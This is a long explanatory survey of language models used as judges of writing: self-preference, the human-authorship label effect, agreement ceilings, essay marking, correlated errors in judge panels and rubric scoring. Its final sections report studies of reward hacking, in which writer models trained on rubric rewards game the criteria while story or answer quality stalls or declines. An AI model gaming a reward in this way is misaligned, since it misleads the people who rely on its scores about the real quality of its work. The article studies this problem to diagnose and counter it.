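A reader commenting on a forum post about Panickssery and colleagues' work suggested a third cause. To judge an answer, a model may first work out its own answer and compare the two. Two copies of the same model are likely to reach the same answer, so the judge will tend to approve its copy's answer even if it doesn't recognize the author.

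Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in how researchers measure self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong is also likely to misjudge other answers to it. If it prefers its own wrong answer, that may look like favoritism, but it might have preferred the same mistake from another model. They estimate that accounting for this could reduce measurement error by 89.6%. Something similar could happen with stories, even though they have no wrong answers. A model that thinks every story should end in reconciliation will write such endings and also score them highly.

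A judge may also favor writing from models related to it. Developers often train new models on text written by older ones. If the judge or a closely related model wrote that text, the new model may have picked up the style the judge prefers. Researchers call this preference leakage. It is hard for outsiders to detect because most laboratories don't disclose their training data.

A small study from November 2026 suggests that a judge's character can affect its scores more than favoritism toward similar models does. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models trained to have different characters score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges only slightly favored stories by models with their own character or from their own family. Judges from the same family as the model that wrote a story were also no better than other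 judges at recognizing that model's character. These results don't support the idea that recognition is a strong cause of self-preference in judging stories. They also mean that adjusting a model's personality may change which stories it prefers, so researchers should retest the judge after such a change.

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference by changing the prompt. The judge chose the better answer on each of the five criteria instead of scoring each answer separately, and the answer that won most of them won overall. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models that strongly favored themselves. The reduction was 69.9% for LongCat and averaged less than 20% for the other three. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first did not help and sometimes made the preference slightly stronger.

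### What an author's name does

So far, the judge has had to infer anything about the author from the text. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested what happens when a label names the author. They chose 30 of Queneau's exercises in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the same anecdote in each of the 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which of the two versions better matched the style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

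| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's version | Models' choices of GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped, so that GPT-4's version appeared to be human | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the author labels raised the share choosing GPT-4's version by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among models. Everyone judged the same texts, so the change in labels explains these increases. Without labels, the models had no overall preference for either author.

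A reader in this experiment might have good reason to trust the label, because Queneau invented the exercises and his version arguably defines each style. The original labels also named him and described GPT-4's text as "AI-generated", which sounds less flattering than "written". Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but only on the models. The effect was about as large, so Queneau's reputation can't be the main explanation for the effect in models.

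In a second experiment, 14 models each wrote all 30 versions and then judged their own and one another's work. Labeling a version as human-written again helped it, this time by 25.8 points. Haverals and Martin also found that the models could cite the same feature of a text as a merit under one label and a fault under the other. They suggest that the models learned a bias against machine writing from human text and from the human preferences used in training.

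This prejudice against machine-made text complicates the idea that recognition causes self-preference. A judge that recognizes a text as machine-made may score it lower, even if the judge wrote it. That might explain why some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred other models' answers to their own, but only if they were better at recognizing their own answers as machine-made, since the other answers were machine-made too.

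Human readers respond to labels on whole stories as well. The psychologists Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg gave 1,682 Americans one story each, of about 1,000 words, as the Cypriot newspaper Politis reported in *Η πολυτέλεια της ανθρώπινης υπογραφής*. Half the stories had false labels. Readers rated GPT-4's stories higher than published human ones, both for quality and for how absorbing they were. They also gave a story higher ratings when it had a human label, whether the story was GPT-4's or a human's. GPT-4's stories with a false human label got the highest ratings, according to the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ's *Не такі вже й помиї* (2026). The researchers think readers liked GPT-4's stories because they were clearer and more direct. The study used only three pairs of stories, though, so the preference for GPT-4 may depend on which stories the researchers picked. This is less of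 a problem for the label effect, because the same stories appeared with both labels.

In one study, readers identified the author correctly only 39.93% of the time, which is worse than chance. They often mistook features of GPT-4's writing for signs of a human author. Familiarity with technology helped, but experience with literature did not.

A model can recognize a famous text even when researchers hide the author's name. In another of Moëll's experiments, a model scored well-known passages higher than stylistic imitations it could not have seen before. The famous names may have inflated the scores, or the imitations may have been worse, since a researcher wrote them and classic authors wrote the originals.

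## Checking a judge model against readers who disagree

A judge model that matches readers on 66% of pairs may be mediocre or close to the best possible, depending on how much the readers disagree. When two readers prefer different stories, the judge's verdict can match only one of them, so even an ideal judge scores below 100%. The agreement ceiling is the best score any judge could reach against a given group of readers.

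### The ceiling for comparisons

Suppose a share p of readers prefers story A to story B. Two readers picked at random agree if both choose A or both choose B:

$$P(\text{two readers agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A judge that gives everyone the same verdict matches the most readers by picking the story that the majority prefers. If p is the fraction of readers who prefer the first of two stories, the judge then matches a random reader with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.

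| Readers who prefer A | Two readers agree | Best judge matches a reader |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The best possible judge agrees with readers more often than they agree with one another, unless they are unanimous or evenly split. A judge that agrees with readers only as often as they agree with one another, as GPT-4 did in Zheng and colleagues' study, usually still has room to improve.

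A real test covers many pairs, and the average agreement between readers doesn't determine the ceiling. Take the 71.4% agreement among experts who compared research reports. Two extreme cases would both produce it:

- **Every pair divides the experts in the same proportion.** Solving p² + (1 − p)² = 0.714 gives p = 0.827, so the ceiling is 82.7%.
- **The experts are unanimous on 42.8% of pairs and evenly split on the rest.** Their agreement is 0.428 + 0.572 × 0.5 = 0.714. No judge can beat 50% on the evenly split pairs, so the ceiling is also 71.4%.

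Any other pattern of disagreement gives a ceiling between these two figures. Lv and colleagues, who collected the comparisons, treat 71.4% as the practical limit, but that is correct only in the second case. Their best judge scored 65.7% on pairs it had not seen in training. They conclude that it had closed most of the gap and that its remaining errors came largely from ambiguous pairs. Guessing would score 50%, so the judge had covered 73% of the distance from guessing to 71.4%, but only 48% of the distance to 82.7%.

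The limit may be higher still, because Lv and colleagues scored the judge against the majority vote of three experts. A majority is steadier than one expert. If each expert prefers report A with probability p, at least two of three will choose it with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For p = 0.827 this is 92%, so the ceiling for their test is somewhere between 71.4% and 92%. The judge may have covered as little as 37% of the distance to that ceiling. Their data don't support the conclusion that most of the judge's errors were unavoidable.

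More readers per pair would narrow the range. Three are not enough, because three verdicts are either unanimous or split 2–1, and the overall agreement rate already determines how often each happens. With four readers, the share of pairs that split 2–2 would differ between the two extreme cases. It would be about 12% if every pair divided readers 82.7 to 17.3, and about 21% if all the disagreement came from evenly divided pairs.

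The ceiling also assumes that the judge has no information about whose verdict it is predicting. A judge that had learned one reader's taste could exceed the ceiling by answering differently for that reader than for others.

### The ceiling for scores

When readers give scores instead of choosing between texts, researchers often report the correlation between the judge's scores and the readers' average. This has a ceiling too. Even a judge that knew the merit of every text exactly would not correlate perfectly with the average of three readers, because their individual deviations don't fully cancel. The ceiling is the square root of the Spearman–Brown reliability for k readers whose scores correlate at r:

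$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}}$$

*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, September 2026) provides suitable data. Six open models wrote short stories after receiving either all the instructions at once or one new instruction per turn. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra did nearly all the automated scoring, and three volunteers scored 100 of the stories on the same five qualities, from 1 to 5.

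The volunteers' alpha for craft was 0.232. Using alpha as an estimate of r, the reliability of their average is 0.696/1.464 = 0.475, and its square root is 0.69. The same calculation gives a ceiling for each quality:

| Quality | Readers' alpha | Estimated ceiling | Judges' correlation with readers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft | 0.232 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.51–0.72 |
| Structure | 0.201 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.50–0.75 |
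| Suitability for the genre | 0.213 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33–0.64 |
| Characterization | 0.077 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.32–0.66 |
| Originality | 0.036 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.27–0.58 |

The judges came close to the ceiling for craft and structure. On craft, their correlation with the panel's average was 0.62, much higher than the roughly 0.33 that would be expected from a fourth volunteer similar to the other three. They had more room to improve on genre, where even the top of the interval is just below the estimated ceiling.

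For characterization and originality, the judges scored above the estimated ceiling. That would be impossible if the ceiling were exact, but the interval for each score includes the ceiling, and an alpha from three readers is a rough estimate. The true ceilings may also be somewhat higher than estimated, because alpha falls when one reader is merely stricter than the others, even though that doesn't change the order of the averages.

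The result for originality is little evidence for or against the judges, because the volunteers agreed so little that their average barely reflects a shared opinion. Ten similar readers would raise the ceiling from 0.32 to 0.52 for originality and from 0.69 to 0.87 for craft. Correlations from studies with different numbers of readers are therefore not directly comparable, even with the same judge and stories.

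### Stories ranked by Reddit votes

The votes of a large community can also provide a steadier standard. *LitBench* takes its stories from r/WritingPrompts, a forum where people post stories in answer to a prompt and others upvote the ones they like. Its test set contains 2,480 pairs of stories, and the story with more upvotes in each pair counts as better.

The researchers tried to remove other reasons for a story to win. They left out stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with similar totals. They kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later, so being visible for longer couldn't explain its lead. Longer stories won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they dropped pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

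The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the winner in 73% of pairs. Several other large models scored about 70%, and two small open ones scored 58% and 60%. Two kinds of model trained on 43,827 older pairs from the forum reached 78%, although they were much smaller than Claude. One was a reward model, and the other learned to name the better story. Training the second kind to explain its choice before naming the story lowered its accuracy to 72%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so a current prompted judge might do better.

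Upvotes show which stories members of this forum liked enough to vote for. When the researchers read 50 pairs, they found that winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline. They acknowledge that the time of posting, the author's reputation and social dynamics can also affect the totals. The votes don't show how many members would prefer one story to the other after reading both, so we can't calculate a ceiling from them. Some labels may also be close to chance, because a story with 14 upvotes can beat one with 10, and a gap of four could easily arise if vote totals vary randomly.

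The preferences that the trained judges learned don't transfer well. In one test, the reward model ranked 64 AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts. Then 46 crowd workers compared the highest-ranked story with the lowest-ranked one, and they chose the highest-ranked story 56.4% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. The stories may have all been very similar, or the crowd workers may have liked different things from the Reddit voters.

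The researchers also tried the reward model on five other collections of writing comparisons, mostly of AI-written text and edited drafts. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth. Its 78% score is good evidence that it can predict which human-written stories this forum will like. Anyone who wants to use it to judge a chatbot's drafts would have to test it on them first.

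### Marking university essays

Academics mark university essays against published criteria, which are a more formal standard than upvotes. OpRaise's May 2026 report, *AI in University Assessment*, compared the official marks of 761 undergraduate psychology essays with marks from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers tried 27 prompts for each model, kept the best, and combined the three models' marks into a weighted average.

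| University | Essays | Same degree band as the human mark | Average difference, out of 100 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.36 |

There are five degree bands, from First to Fail. On weighted kappa, another measure of agreement, the Cambridge result was close to what OpRaise would expect between two human markers. The other two results were lower, so a university can't rely on a result from elsewhere.

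The models' marks were closer to the middle than the human marks. If a human gave an essay 75, the models usually gave it several points less, and if a human gave it 50, they gave it several points more. The models' marks had between 47% and 82% of the spread of the human marks. Deborah Talmi, who leads the project, said in a University of Cambridge announcement (2026) that grading by such models "underestimates brilliance".

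The models also gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with more varied vocabulary, more complex sentences and more connecting words. These effects were small, but the academics' marks had almost no relation to any of these features, so the models had a length bias relative to these markers.

A smaller study found a similar pull toward the middle. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria, with four ways of prompting. The average overall mark looked reasonable, between 3.6 points below and 7.3 points above the human average of 66.1, because marks that were too high and too low canceled out. For a single essay, the gap ranged from 24 points too low to 21 too high, and for organization alone, from 37 too low to 40 too high.

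The study's statistical model predicted that the language models would give an essay with a human mark of 50 about 16 points more, and one with a human mark of 80 about 13 points less. The language models' marks for these two essays would therefore differ by only about one point, compared with 30 points for the human marker. Showing the language models examples of human marks and feedback made only a modest and inconsistent difference.

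Some of this pull would appear even if the second marker were human. Suppose two academics' marks correlate at 0.5 and have the same average, 62, and the same spread. Some of the essays that the first gave 75 were lucky to get it, so the second will give that group an average of 62 + 0.5 × 13 = 68.5, which looks like a failure to recognize excellent work. Low marks are pulled up in the same way. Kay and colleagues probably strengthened this effect by choosing essays to cover the full range of one marker's marks, since extreme marks are more likely to be partly due to luck.

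It probably doesn't explain everything. With the same correlation of 0.5 and an average of 66, a second academic would give essays marked 50 about 8 points more, which is half the gap that Kay and colleagues predict. The marks of a judge that measured merit with no random error would have about 71% (the square root of 0.5) of the spread of these human marks. OpRaise's higher figures are compatible with that, but 47% suggests that the models did avoid high and low marks. To settle this, researchers would need several academics to mark each essay independently, which is why Kay and colleagues recommend comparing the models with a consensus mark.

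A university could stretch the models' marks to restore the spread, but this would not correct the order of the essays, which often differed from the markers' order (the rank correlation was 0.36).

### High agreement on school writing

The most favorable result comes from No More Marking, which has an interest in it because it sells schools an assessment service that uses AI judges. In the service, judges compare pupils' writing two pieces at a time, and a program combines the verdicts into a scale. Customers can choose how much of the judging to leave to AI, and the company recommends 90%. Its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* covers about 70,000 pieces by pupils in Years 7 to 9 (roughly ages 11 to 14) at 177 UK secondary schools. The AI judges agreed with 83% of 133,983 decisions by teachers. The company says this is similar to the usual agreement between humans in its projects,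 but doesn't give the figure for humans.

OpRaise's rank correlations can be converted into roughly comparable figures. If marks follow a bell curve, the models and the markers would put two random essays in the same order about 73% of the time at Cambridge, 67% at Nottingham and 62% at Manchester Metropolitan. The school result is still clearly better.

Comparing texts may be easier for the models than marking them. A judge that only picks the better piece can't cluster its marks in the middle of the scale, and No More Marking reports that its AI judges made baffling errors when they marked pieces one at a time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in Lv and colleagues' test GPT-5 matched the experts about as often when it scored each research report separately (60.3% of pairs) as when it compared them directly (59.9%).

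The pairs were probably also easier, because writing by young teenagers at 177 schools is likely to vary more than essays by students on a few psychology degrees. Lv and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately paired the two best reports for each question. If two teachers also agree 83% of the time, the ceiling is between 83% and 91%, so these judges may be close to it.

The company says that human error caused all the very large disagreements it has found. In the largest, the handwriting was hard to read, and the AI's typed transcription showed that the writing was good. The company had a commercial reason to blame human error, and independent readers who didn't know which verdict was the AI's would be a better test. Its examples also don't rule out a shared preference that slightly shifts many close decisions, since such a preference would rarely produce a big disagreement.

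### What a spot check can show

Most people who use a judge model can't collect thousands of human verdicts. Instead, they ask a few people to judge a small sample, then check how often the model agrees with them.

How much this comparison shows depends first on the number of pairs of texts. If a judge matches readers on 70% of pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points with 100 pairs, 4.5 points with 400 and 3 points with 1,000. Singh and colleagues ran a separate check on 30 pairs, each judged by a single reader. The judge model agreed with the reader on overall quality in 40% of them, with a 95% interval from about 25% to 58%. Readers could also call a tie, so guessing would score less than 50%. The check is too small to show whether the judge was poor or reasonably good. It also can't show how far the judge was from the ceiling, because no two readers saw the same pair.

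If a researcher can collect 300 readings, using 300 pairs with one reader each gives the most precise match rate, but using 100 pairs with three readers each also shows how much the readers disagree. A sensible compromise is to give most pairs one reader and a smaller, randomly chosen set four or more. The researcher can then estimate the ceiling from the smaller set and use the full set to get a more precise match rate.

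The choice of readers can matter more than their number. Trained writers and lay readers preferred different imitations of famous authors, so a judge that matched one group perfectly would often have been wrong by the standard of the other. Testing the judge against a thousand lay readers would measure lay preference precisely but wouldn't show whether the judge suits a literary magazine. The test texts also have to resemble those the judge will evaluate in use, as the Reddit judge's poor results elsewhere show.

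Even a large check with the right readers can miss a bias if it reports only one match rate. Here are two invented judges, one of which favors longer stories:

| | Judge with no length bias | Judge that favors length |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate when readers prefer the longer story | 75% | 90% |
| Match rate when readers prefer the shorter story | 75% | 60% |
| Overall, if readers prefer the longer story in 50% of pairs | 75% | 75% |
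| Overall, if readers prefer the longer story in 65% of pairs | 75% | 80% |

The two judges look identical in a balanced sample, and the biased judge looks better in a sample like the Reddit pairs before the researchers balanced them. The bias appears only when the pairs are separated by which story the readers preferred, which requires a larger sample. With 100 pairs in each group, a gap between 90% and 60% would be obvious, but detecting a gap between 78% and 72% would require about 400 in each.

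A judge can also rank texts well and still score some of them unfairly. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 631 debate speeches, each rated from 1 to 5 by 15 people. Some models agreed with individual readers at least as well as the readers agreed with one another. Yet the stronger models gave lower scores than the readers overall, and the gap depended on the speech's source. Qwen2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts about 4, close to the readers' scores. It gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the readers' scores. The readers may have been too generous to GPT-2, but a single correlation would not have shown the difference.

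The match rate is especially misleading when almost all the texts are acceptable. If 95 of 100 chatbot replies are fine, a judge that approves everything is right 95% of the time and catches none of the bad ones. Google warned of this in guidance reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) and recommended chance-corrected measures such as kappa, which would be 0 for this judge.

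### Why a panel of judges may not help

Google's guidance also recommends running at least two models and comparing their verdicts. This helps find texts on which the models differ, but it is less useful as a substitute for human readers because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

As with human readers, averaging cancels only independent errors. If every judge adds half a point for length, so does their average. A majority vote can even make a shared bias worse. Suppose each of nine judges has a 60% chance of choosing the padded version of a story, and their votes are otherwise independent. The majority will choose the padded version 73% of the time. If each judge is right on 75% of ordinary pairs, the majority will be right on 95% of them. A spot check of mostly ordinary pairs would therefore show a large improvement over a single judge, even though the panel is more vulnerable to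 padding.

Researchers can express this dependence as an effective number of judges. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.206 among ten open models that compared pairs of texts, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited supply of similar judges would be worth fewer than five. Ten votes for the same text are therefore much weaker evidence than they seem. Using different model families, prompts or training runs did not eliminate the shared errors.

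In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation between judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges provided only as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

These studies count a judge as wrong when it differs from a label, but with writing, the label may reflect a minority preference. Suppose 83% of readers prefer story A, but the one reader who supplied the label preferred B. Every good judge will choose A, and the researcher will record a shared error. If readers split this way on every pair, nine ideal judges would be "wrong" together on 17% of pairs, even with no bias. Shared errors are stronger evidence of bias when they go in the same direction. In about half of the cases where all nine judges were wrong, they had chosen the label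 "contradiction", although it was correct for only 16.5% of all items.

On the university essays, OpRaise's three models agreed with one another more than with the human markers. Averaging their marks did not remove the tendency toward the middle, because all three models shared it. Without human marks for comparison, the researchers could easily have mistaken the models' agreement for accuracy.

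A panel helps with random errors and with biases that point in opposite directions. If one judge favors the first story and another favors the second, their biases partly cancel. Shared biases require a different method. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of the text's quality and other influences that affect several judges, such as verbosity. It tries to separate quality from these influences using patterns in how the judges' scores vary together. Across 12 test collections, it reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores.

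The program doesn't need human labels, but it has to select one of the patterns as quality. With numerical scores, it selects the strongest by default. If the strongest pattern is the judges' shared tendency to score long or ornate writing highly, the program will count that as quality and remove something else. Zhao and colleagues suggest a small set of human ratings as a safeguard. For fiction, the result could depend on who supplies them, since trained writers' ratings might lead the program to select one pattern and lay readers' ratings another.

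## Written rubrics, and training a writer model on them

A panel of judges still answers the original question of which story is better. A rubric breaks that question into smaller ones, such as whether the plot makes sense and whether the dialogue sounds natural. The judge or reader answers each of them, and a formula combines the answers into a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + \dots + w_n g_n}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

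Each g is 1 if the text meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the weight of that criterion. A rubric for the Hawaii blog post might give a weight of 3 to practical advice, 2 to vivid description and 1 to correct spelling. A post that meets the criteria for advice and spelling but not description scores 4/6, or 0.67. With weights of 1, 4 and 1, the same post scores 0.33.

Readers may agree more easily on small questions than on overall quality, but they don't always. The experts, for example, agreed poorly about the coherence of stories. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, adds that finer grading scales lower agreement. A reader's overall impression can also bias their answers to specific questions, which is called the halo effect. Someone who loved a story may credit it for dialogue they would have faulted in a story they disliked.

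People who disagree about what makes writing good can still disagree about which criteria a rubric should include and how much weight each should get. Motwani and colleagues used 13 criteria for short fiction, one of which is whether the story leaves readers with lingering curiosity. A detective story that explains everything might score poorly on this criterion, though many readers of detective stories want everything explained.

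Some rubrics leave the weights to the judge. A judge prompt in *PReMISE* (2026) lists the criteria and tells the model to use its own judgment about which ones matter for a given pair of replies, so readers can see the criteria but not the weights that decide the verdict.

### Lawyers with and without a rubric

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly compared the two ways of judging. (This is not the Yang team that measured self-preference.) They chose legal work, such as memos, checklists and client emails, which also has no answer key. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents for 30 tasks at three levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate in depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance.

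The researchers then recruited 51 practicing lawyers. For each task, a lawyer either scored one document from each level with a rubric written by legal experts, or compared the three documents in pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task.

| | Rubric scores | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that matched the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers | 0.150 | 0.908 |
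| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Pooling accounts for much of the gap in the second row, where the rubric looks almost useless. About 17 lawyers judged each task by each method. If each one independently picks the better document 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 will be right 93% of the time. At 54.2%, a majority will be right only 64% of the time, so a 13-point difference between single judgments becomes a 29-point difference between panels.

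Rubric scores often did not reflect the intended differences between documents. When Yang and colleagues compared two documents from different levels on a single criterion, both received the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. The rubrics may have missed what made the better documents better, or the instruction to be "excellent" may have changed things that a lawyer checking for specific content has no reason to reward.

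One of those things was length. The document from the higher level was longer in 99.3% of pairs, so a judge that always picked the longer document would have easily beaten the lawyers. To test how much length mattered, the researchers had Claude rewrite the weaker documents to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then repeated 300 of their comparisons, and the share in which they chose the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

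The researchers split the original lead into a part due to length, L, and a remainder, Q, by assuming that being shorter hurts a document as much as being longer helps it:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so length accounts for about 66% of the lead. With length balanced, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent document 57% of the time, not much more often than it scored higher on the rubric. The longer versions may also have contained better analysis, in which case this calculation attributes some real improvement to length. The time saving is better established than the accuracy gain, although the lawyers may have been quick partly because they relied on length.

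All eight judge models tested also matched the intended order more often with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 matched it 89.0% of the time with comparisons and 46.5% with rubrics. Its 89.0% is far above the lawyers' 66.9%, but the longer document was nearly always the intended winner, so a judge with a strong length bias would also have done very well.

GPT-5.4's rubric scores matched the intended order only 42.7% of the time, less often than guessing would. It gave the better documents more points for good features but also deducted more for faults, perhaps because longer documents contain more to criticize. Ignoring the deductions improved the order of its scores considerably.

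*SoK* objects that the three levels raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real legal answers, it argues, differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics record coverage well. Yang and colleagues partly answered this by generating documents strong on some qualities and weak on others. GPT-5.4 still did better with comparisons, by 58% to 45%, but the lawyers did not judge these documents. Researchers can also combine the methods. *SoK* reports that on US law exams, a judge that compared answers using the rubric did as well as one that scored each answer against it.

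### Whether a criterion can be put into words

A rubric works only if its wording conveys what the criteria mean. Spangher and colleagues tested how well language models can pass a concept to one another:

1. The first model receives a description of a concept, such as "this joke ends with a surprise", and labels a set of texts yes or no.
2. The second model sees 30 of the labeled texts but not the description. It writes the rule that it thinks produced the labels.
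3. The first model applies this new rule to texts that the second model has not seen.
4. The researchers compare these labels with the ones the original description gives for the same texts.

They measured recovery in bits of mutual information, which is how much one set of labels reveals about the other. If each set is half yes and half no, 50% agreement gives 0 bits, 90% gives 0.53 and full agreement gives 1. The results were usually near the bottom of this scale. When Llama-70B was used for both roles, it recovered an average of 0.043 bits over 449 concepts, equivalent to about 62% agreement if the labels were evenly split.

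The researchers then asked which concepts stronger models would handle better. They compared 14 open models, from 1.2 to 73 billion parameters, on 1,270 concepts. They used a slightly different measure, based on how closely each model's labels matched the consensus of the other models. The threshold for success was the strongest models' score on simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

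| Result as models became more capable | Concepts | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the threshold | 321 | Setup and punchline, endings |
| Still improving | 884 | Consistent worldbuilding, a scene with a goal and a conflict |
| Leveled off below the threshold | 65 | Comic voice, a community's in-jokes |

The concepts that reached the threshold were often local patterns that a model can find in one part of a text. The concepts that leveled off depended more often on who wrote the text and for whom. Adding examples to the description barely helped with these.

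"Comic voice" may have failed partly because of the test material. Of the 65 concepts that leveled off, 41 were about humor, and Spangher and colleagues had tested the models on these using short Reddit jokes by unnamed people. A one-line joke has little room for a persona. When they switched to published humor pieces of 250 to 1,500 words, recovery of these concepts rose by 0.066 bits for one model, while recovery of a matched group of other concepts did not improve. Parody and experiments with form improved the most.

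The list of 65 is also unstable. When the researchers repeated the analysis on each half of the texts, only 15 of the 65 leveled off in both. They also tried GPT-5.6, a much stronger model, which lifted none of the 65 above the threshold and only one of 65 comparison concepts. It also agreed less with the smaller models on the simple rules, even though it applied those rules more accurately. Agreement with weaker models is a poor measure of a stronger one, so this test doesn't show that "comic voice" is beyond current models.

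People seem to do better on these concepts. Spangher and colleagues found published studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and agreement was moderate or high for 28 of those (76%). They found no study for the other 28 concepts, so the 76% doesn't describe the whole list. Some of the studies are also only loosely related to the concept. For a personal comic voice, the closest study didn't involve judging writing, but compared people's ratings of their own sense of humor with ratings by two people close to them.

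The opposite problem, where models label a concept consistently but people disagree about it, may matter more for rubrics. Human studies existed for 679 of the concepts that models could label consistently or were on course to, and people agreed poorly on 53% of those 679. Many of the poor results come from a single set of craft tests, so the exact share is uncertain. Even so, a researcher who keeps only the criteria that models apply consistently may get steady scores on questions that readers disagree about.

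### Using a rubric as a reward

A rubric can supply the scores for reinforcement learning. The training program compares each story's score with the average for stories written for the same prompt, then reinforces stories above the average and discourages those below it. If four stories score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7, so the program reinforces the first story and discourages the last. If all four score 0.95, the program reinforces none of them, even if one is much better than the rest.

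This method rewards whatever raises the score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of a model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion "well-organized" regardless of the content. This is reward hacking, because the score rises but the quality it is supposed to measure does not. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), argues that it often occurs because developers have compressed a complex goal into a single number. Rubrics are meant to spell out the goal, but the training program still adds up the results for each criterion and uses only the total.

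A rubric can fail because the judge applies it badly or because it leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the judges' work.

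The weak judge increasingly gave credit for criteria that the answers did not meet. Early in training on medical questions, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge newly counted as met. By the end, they rejected 65%. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge sometimes accepted an answer that had only one of two required elements, or gave credit for a claim that the answer only implied or for one on roughly the right topic.

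Training with the stronger judge did not solve the other problem. The three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but without it they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

The checkers without a rubric are language models with their own biases, so their judgments are not a ground truth. But length bias doesn't explain why they preferred the original model, since judge models usually favor longer answers and training had made the answers much longer.

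Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics included too little about what to avoid. They sorted almost 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, while only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list the facts that a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer could be misleading or tedious.

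They did not test fiction, but a rubric for stories could easily have the same fault. A writer model can satisfy "sensory detail" by describing the smell of every room. The 13 fiction criteria include warnings against faults such as moralizing and excessive exposition, but none against describing smells too often.

### A fixed rubric for fiction

Motwani and colleagues observed reward hacking when they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write short stories that maximized its score on a fixed rubric. The reward climbed steadily, nearly to its maximum. But when GPT-5.2 compared the trained model's stories with the original model's, the trained model's win rate fluctuated without consistent improvement. Over several runs, it settled early at roughly 55% to 65%.

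The stories also repeated phrases more often than the original model's stories did, and a few contained text that wasn't English. In one, stray symbols appeared where the opening sentence should have said how long the heroine had been a reporter. The entropy of the model's word choices, a measure of how varied they are, fell to 73% of its starting value.

To see when overall story quality starts to suffer, the researchers trained several models for 200 steps, each on a single criterion, such as plot coherence or character development. Performance on that criterion improved throughout, but overall story quality improved only until about step 100 and then declined. Training with a judge that scores only character development apparently helps the whole story at first, but later gains in character development make the rest of the story worse.

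Several research groups have tried to stop the writer from adapting to a fixed target. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't always rewarded. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria during training once they no longer separate good outputs from bad ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that such changes respond only to tricks the writer has already learned. It instead simulates cheating and repairs the rubric before training starts. Motwani and colleagues combine comparisons with a schedule for adding criteria.

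### Adding criteria one at a time

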